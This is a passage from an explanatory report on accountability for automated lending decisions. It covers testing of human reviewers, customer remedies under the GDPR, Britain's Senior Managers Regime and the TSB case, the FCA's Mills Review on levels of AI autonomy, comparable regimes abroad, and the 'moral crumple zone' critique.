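Review time is a weaker test than planted cases because an experienced reviewer can be fast and right. *Stuck on Suggestions* says the evidence is ambiguous on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. A lender can study the effect on its own reviewers by comparing the share of planted cases they catch in busy and quiet weeks. It should not reward long reviews, or staff will leave files open to add time.

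### Repayment of overturned loans

Once loans approved on review have run for a year or two, the lender can see how many defaulted. It should count corrections separately from exceptions. Corrected loans such as Ines's should default about as often as the model predicts from the corrected data. Exceptions such as a loan to Tomasz would break even if about 7.7 percent defaulted, assuming the lender's usual profit on a repaid loan and usual loss on a default.

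A single year has too few loans to show much. If all 63 overturned loans were exceptions at the break-even rate, about five would default, but chance could easily produce anything from one to nine. Over five years there would be 315 such loans and about 24 expected defaults. Forty defaults would suggest that the reviewers were too generous, and only six would suggest that they were too strict, because reviewers who approve just the safest exceptions are probably turning away others who would have been worth lending to.

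Repayment data cannot directly show whether reviewers were right to uphold a refusal, because the lender never made the loan. The field experiments on lending discretion partly avoided this problem by assigning applications at random, but a lender in the EU is not allowed to approve people who fail its assessment just to see whether they repay. A credit bureau may be able to tell the lender how refused applicants later repaid similar loans elsewhere, if data protection law allows it. Applicants who found another lender are probably better risks than those who did not, so these records would make the upheld refusals look more mistaken than they were.

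## Holding a named person to account

If tests show that a lender's reviewers miss most mistakes, the lender is answerable to the customers it wrongly refused, no matter who inside it was careless. An individual at the lender has no contract with the customer, and a regulator can normally punish her only for her own conduct. A lender can therefore be liable when no individual is, and a regulator can fine an executive even if no customer receives compensation.

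### What a customer can obtain

Suppose the reviewer had also overlooked Ines's freelance income and upheld her refusal. She could take the matter further in several ways.

| Route | Against whom | What she may obtain | What she probably will not obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | The lender or the credit bureau | An order to correct her data or carry out a proper review | Compensation or the loan |
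| Ombudsman | The lender | A fresh look at her application, a corrected record, compensation | The loan, if the lender's judgement was legitimate |
| Court | The lender or the credit bureau | Compensation for damage she can prove, or an order to comply with the law | Money for a breach that did her no harm |
| Financial regulator | The lender, and in some countries a senior manager | Nothing individually, though the regulator may make the lender compensate a whole group | A ruling on her own case |

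Article 82 of the GDPR lets Ines claim for financial loss and for distress. The CJEU held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that the customer has to show that the breach caused damage. If another lender charges Ines €277 a month for three years instead of €250, her loss is €972. The first lender's software can help her prove that the breach caused this loss, because it puts her default probability below the cut-off once it counts her whole income.

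A customer's claim is against the lender, which decides how to use her data. The reviewer is not liable to her under the GDPR as long as he works within the lender's instructions. British customers also have no claim against a senior manager for breaking the regulator's rules for individuals.

An ombudsman is usually cheaper than a court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service charges customers nothing, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. But ombudsmen tend not to overrule a lender's commercial judgement, so they can do more for Ines, whose income figure was wrong, than for Tomasz, whose data were correct.

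### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime for banks in March 2016, after the financial crisis, and extended it to most other authorised lenders in December 2019. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which records for the regulator the parts of the business that person answers for. Banks and the largest other firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If the head of lending's statement covers "automated credit decisions and customer reviews", it is clear who is responsible for reviews, whereas a broader phrase such as "retail products" leaves room for dispute.

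According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA and the PRA have maintained that firms do not need a separate senior manager for AI. The law firm expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who usually runs the technology, and the chief risk officer. But it doubts that the manager in charge of credit applications or complaints could escape responsibility by pointing to those two.

The statement matters because of the duty of responsibility in section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To sanction a senior manager under it, the FCA has to show that:

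1. the lender broke a relevant requirement,
2. the manager was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred, and
3. she did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in her position to prevent or end the breach.

The regulators bear the burden of proof, as the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* confirms. The original wording of the section would have required the manager to prove that she had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament removed that rule in May 2016.

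"Relevant requirement" mainly means the Act and the rules that regulators make under it. It does not normally include data protection law. If a lender breaks Article 22C of the UK GDPR by offering sham reviews, the ICO can act against the lender, but the FCA can pursue the manager only if the same facts also break a financial rule. They will often break one, such as the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

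The Act also allows action against a senior manager who was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach or who broke one of the conduct rules for individuals. In those cases the FCA looks for personal culpability, meaning conduct that was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard. Under *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, part of its enforcement manual, the FCA will not discipline a manager "simply because a regulatory failure has occurred" in her area. She still needs to have delegated and supervised properly.

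A manager who loses such a case may receive a public censure, a fine or a ban from the industry. FCA rules forbid the firm from paying the fine for her.

### A review that never changed a refusal

Helen heads consumer lending at a fictional British bank. Over 18 months, 1,800 customers ask for a human review, and the reviewers uphold every refusal. A low overturn rate proves little, but none in 1,800 is hard to explain innocently. If one refusal in a hundred had been wrong, competent reviewers would have changed about 18. They could plausibly have changed none only if fewer than about one in 600 was wrong.

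No rule sets a minimum number of overturns, so the FCA has to show that the bank broke some other rule. Suppose internal audit plants 40 files with obvious mistakes among the reviewers' cases, and the reviewers uphold all 40 refusals. They explain that they can only confirm a refusal or refer it to the credit policy team, which has never answered a referral. But the bank's letters have told customers that an employee with the power to change the decision reconsidered their case. The FCA would then have a strong argument that the bank broke the Consumer Duty.

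Next, the FCA has to connect the reviews to Helen. She might say that the reviewers work in the complaints department, under a colleague. The FCA would start with her statement of responsibilities and the bank's management responsibilities map, but would also consider how the bank worked in practice, using minutes, emails and telephone recordings. If Helen's team wrote the reviewers' instructions and received their monthly figures, the organisation chart will not help her much. Her colleague may be responsible too.

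The last condition is the hardest to prove. The FCA compares what Helen did with what a competent manager would have done in the same position at the same time, so it may not judge her by what people learned later.

| What Helen did | Likely effect on the case against her |
|---|---|
| Saw the zero in 18 monthly reports and never asked about it | Strong case, because she had the warning and did nothing |
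| Received reports that showed response times but no results | Still a serious case, because a manager has to ensure adequate reporting |
| Asked in the third month, ordered an independent test and received falsified results | Weak case, unless she had reason to distrust them |
| Asked for more reviewers, but the executive committee refused | Depends on whether she told the board and limited automatic refusals in the meantime |
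| Took over six weeks before the audit and began by asking about reviews | Weak case, though her predecessor may have to explain the earlier months |

She can leave the daily running of reviews to a deputy with the necessary skill and seniority, but she remains responsible and has to keep checking. Asking one question each quarter, and recording the answer and any action in the minutes, could decide whether her case falls in the first or third row of the table. The minutes would also help if the case arises years later, when nobody remembers the conversation.

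### The TSB case

The closest technology case concerns a bank's computer platform, not a credit model. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved their data to a new system over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile, telephone and branch services failed. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) reports that 1.9 million customers were affected and that the bank did not resolve the problems until December.

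SABIS, an IT group owned by TSB's Spanish parent company, had built the new platform with the help of other suppliers. On 5 April it wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready, but some tests were unfinished and the suppliers' own assurances came with caveats. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, wrote a memorandum recommending the move, in which a single paragraph stated that the bank could rely on SABIS's confirmation. He had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' assurances, and the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter. He had also not made sure that SABIS was formally reassessed after smaller launches had problems.

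Abarca's statement of responsibilities made him responsible for the bank's technology and the migration. He shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, but the relationship with SABIS was his responsibility. The PRA concluded that he had broken Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB followed the rules on outsourcing. It made no finding that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

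The fine was £116,600, or 15 percent of his annual income of about £777,000. Settling early reduced it by 30 percent to £81,620. The two regulators had already fined TSB a total of £48.5 million, nearly 600 times as much. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes the case against him as the first action for breach of the Senior Manager Conduct Rules.

A lender that buys a credit model should note that the supplier's confidence counted for little. If Helen's supplier writes that its model is accurate and its explanations are sound, she needs to know who tested that, on which applicants, and what remained unfinished. Her firm's ownership of the supplier would not excuse her, because the PRA also applies its outsourcing rules within corporate groups.

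The case is a limited precedent. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning, and the PRA relied on a conduct rule rather than the duty of responsibility. The failure was also obvious, because customers complain within minutes when they cannot open their banking app. By contrast, 1,800 people who receive a letter upholding their refusal may never find out that the review was worthless.

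The number of investigations is also a poor guide to the number of sanctions, because an investigation can end without a finding against the manager. According to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. The law firm expected more fines within two years.

### What counts as reasonable for AI

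It is unclear how far these principles settle cases involving newer AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves a tool after a successful trial, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The tool cuts the average time to an outcome from a month to two days and reaches the usual result for 95 percent of customers, but fails badly for the rest. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable.

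Among 10,000 customers, 500 would receive a bad result. Whether the manager acted reasonably should depend partly on what happened to those 500. If she had measured how many of them human review would catch, and limited the tool's use accordingly, her conduct would be much easier to defend than if she had only mentioned that customers could ask for a review.

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (20 January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee pressed the regulators on this uncertainty. It concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on the level of assurance that senior managers need before they rely on AI. Some evidence to the committee suggested that managers struggled to assess opaque tools, particularly the harm those tools might do to consumers.

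*The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, sets out five levels of AI autonomy. A person uses AI as a tool at the first level, works together with it at the second, and makes the decision after the AI recommends one at the third. At the fourth, the AI prepares a decision and a person authorises it. At the fifth, the AI acts within set boundaries while a person monitors it. The review found that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels. Oversight becomes harder at the fourth, and at the fifth a firm may struggle to show that any person had meaningful control.

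Consumer lending reached something like the fifth level long before modern AI, with software that refuses everyone below a cut-off score while managers watch the weekly figures. A clerk who signs whatever the software recommends is at the fourth level. A lender with a traditional scorecard may already be unable to show who controls its refusals, though the review treats these levels mostly as a future problem.

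None of the firms that responded to the review wanted to abandon personal accountability. The review described it as particularly useful in a race to adopt AI, because a firm might accept fines as a cost of business, while a manager would be less inclined to accept losing her career. It also supported clearer guidance on reasonable steps.

In its statement on the review, the FCA defended its reliance on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which it called critical to keeping pace with change. Its October 2026 examples of good and poor practice do not specify how many planted mistakes Helen's reviewers should catch before she may rely on the reviewers.

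### The 2026 reforms

MPs wanted more guidance, but the government and the regulators aim to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which responds to a consultation with 58 replies, announced in April that the government would repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities. The FCA and PRA would decide in their own rules what firms must provide. For some senior roles, a firm would assess the candidate itself and then only notify the regulator of the appointment, instead of waiting for approval.

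The duty of responsibility would remain, and managers appointed by notification would have the same obligations as other managers. Most respondents supported the change to the statements, but some warned that firms might record responsibilities less consistently.

The government put these changes into the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which entered the House of Lords on 19 May. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the bill had reached committee stage and could become law by the end of the year, though politics might delay it. Smaller changes took effect in April and July under the regulators' existing powers. The law firm expected the regulators to consult on the larger ones in the second half of 2026.

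A lender would be unwise to stop keeping precise statements, whatever the new rules require. The FCA uses them as evidence of who was responsible. Without one, Helen and her colleague in complaints would have to rely on old emails to argue their case. A precise statement can also protect Helen if the fault lay in a part of the process she did not run.

### Australia, Ireland and the United States

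Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Its accountable persons must act with due skill, care and diligence, and take reasonable steps to prevent a material breach of listed financial laws, including the consumer credit law. The rules also require executives to hold responsibility for dispute resolution and customer remediation. A bank therefore has to decide who answers for correcting its mistakes as well as who answers for lending.

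An Australian executive who fails in these duties does not face a personal fine for the failure itself, but she may be fined if she was knowingly involved in the firm's breach. Regulators can disqualify her, and the firm must cut her bonus. The firm has to hold back at least 40 percent of variable pay for four years, so there is usually unpaid bonus left to cut. An executive with a large bonus could lose more than Abarca was fined, but one with a high fixed salary and a small bonus would lose little besides her job.

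Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime, which began in July 2024, is closer to the British model. Senior executives at banks, insurers and some investment firms have statements of responsibilities and a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas. The Central Bank of Ireland can fine an individual up to €1 million. The 2023 Act that established the regime also lets the Central Bank pursue a person directly. Previously, it had to prove that the firm had committed a breach and then that the person had participated in it. Non-bank lenders were outside the executive regime when it began, although the Act's conduct standards bind their staff.

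Banks elsewhere in the EU have a weaker version of these duties. Under the 2024 amendments to the Capital Requirements Directive, which member states had to apply from January 2026, banks must draw up statements of their senior managers' roles and duties and a map of how these fit together. If Ines borrowed from a German bank, a supervisor should be able to tell from those documents who was in charge of its reviews.

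The United States has no comparable regime. Banking agencies can fine or ban individuals for breaking the law, engaging in unsafe practices or breaching their duties to the bank, but no general rule makes banks record in advance who answers for each area. The regulator therefore has to reconstruct who was responsible, which it can do when the stakes are high enough. In 2020, John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, agreed with the OCC to pay $17.5 million and accept a ban from banking over sales practices in which staff had opened accounts without customers' consent. Colorado's ADMT Act places its review duties on firms and does not require them to name a responsible executive.

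### Whether the customer can learn the name

A regulator that asks for the name of a responsible executive will get it, but a customer may not. The CJEU considered a customer's request for names in its *Pankki S* ruling of June 2023 (case C-579/21). An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also its customer, learned that in 2013 colleagues had looked at his customer data. In 2018, after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked at it, when and why. The bank explained that its internal auditors had been investigating a possible conflict of interest, but it refused to name them.

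The Court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. It did not give him a general right to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions. A customer can obtain those names only if they are essential to exercising his GDPR rights, and the employees' rights must also be taken into account.

Suppose Jonas asks who reviewed his refusal because he wants to know whether that person took part in the original decision and had authority to change it. The lender can tell him that the reviewer was a senior underwriter who had authority over loans of this size and had not seen the application before. That gives him what he needs, so the name is probably not essential. It might become essential if he had reason to believe that the reviewer was, say, his former business partner.

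The dates may be more useful to Jonas than the name. If he sent a bank statement on 3 December and received his answer on the 10th, but the log shows no access to his file in between, he has good evidence that nobody reviewed anything.

Senior managers have less privacy, since anyone can look up a firm's approved senior managers and their official functions in Britain's Financial Services Register. The register does not show their statements of responsibilities, and the names of the functions can be uninformative. Abarca's was "Other Overall Responsibility", from which a TSB customer could not have learned that he ran the bank's technology. Some lenders have several people with that same function.

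Access could narrow, as some respondents to the Treasury's consultation suggested abolishing the statutory directory of financial staff. The Treasury did not commit to this and noted that the regulators decide the directory's scope and what they publish. Australia's regulators also keep a register of accountable persons, but it does not appear to be open to the public.

A customer claims compensation from the lender, so she does not need an executive's name, but a name can help her get a complaint past a call centre. A more useful reform would be to publish one sentence for each lender stating which senior manager is responsible for reviews of automated decisions. This would reveal nothing about the staff who handle individual files.

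### Elish's objection

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people can take the blame for automated systems they hardly control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

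One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light in the control room led operators to think it had closed, and much of the blame fell on them. In another, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 switched itself off over the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. In both cases, people had formal control at the critical moment, but the system had left them badly prepared to use it.

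When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, the reviewer is the most obvious person to blame, because his name is on the file, he had the power to approve the loan, and he clicked "uphold". But if he had 200 files to review that day and a screen that hid the bank statements, dismissing him would protect the managers who designed his job.

The usual reply is that responsibility is fair as long as authority, information and resources match it. The British rules partly apply this principle to senior managers. The FCA has to consider what a competent person could have done in the manager's position, so Helen could answer that the committee refused her request for reviewers. The reviewer has less protection because, although the FCA looks for personal culpability before it disciplines him, his employer can dismiss him under ordinary employment law. A lender that wants to be fair should therefore record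 how many files each reviewer had and what the screen displayed, and check both before it blames anyone.

Abarca does not fit Elish's description well. The PRA's notice describes him as instrumental in an earlier decision to postpone the migration, so he had some power over its timing. He knew that tests were unfinished, and he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB. Still, committees and a board also oversaw the project, and fining one executive can make a collective failure look like a personal one. The much larger fines on the bank reduce that risk.

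The reply works less well when authority, information and resources belong to different people. Suppose Helen sets the cut-off, the chief operations officer runs the model, and the head of complaints employs the reviewers. Helen never sees the model's errors, the operations officer cannot change the cut-off, and the head of complaints has no budget for training. Each may have taken every step that was reasonable in their position. The bank is still liable to its customers, but the FCA might be unable to prove misconduct by any individual. *The Mills Review* warned of a similar gap with autonomous AI, but it can also arise from the way an ordinary organisation divides responsibilities.

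A lender can close this gap before anything goes wrong. The manager whose statement covers reviews should be able to stop automatic refusals, receive the results of planted cases and spend money on reviewers without asking a colleague. She does not need to understand the model's code to do this, which weakens the argument that opaque tools make accountability unfair. If the lender will not give one manager all three powers, the chief executive should take the responsibility, because he or she can overrule all the departments involved.
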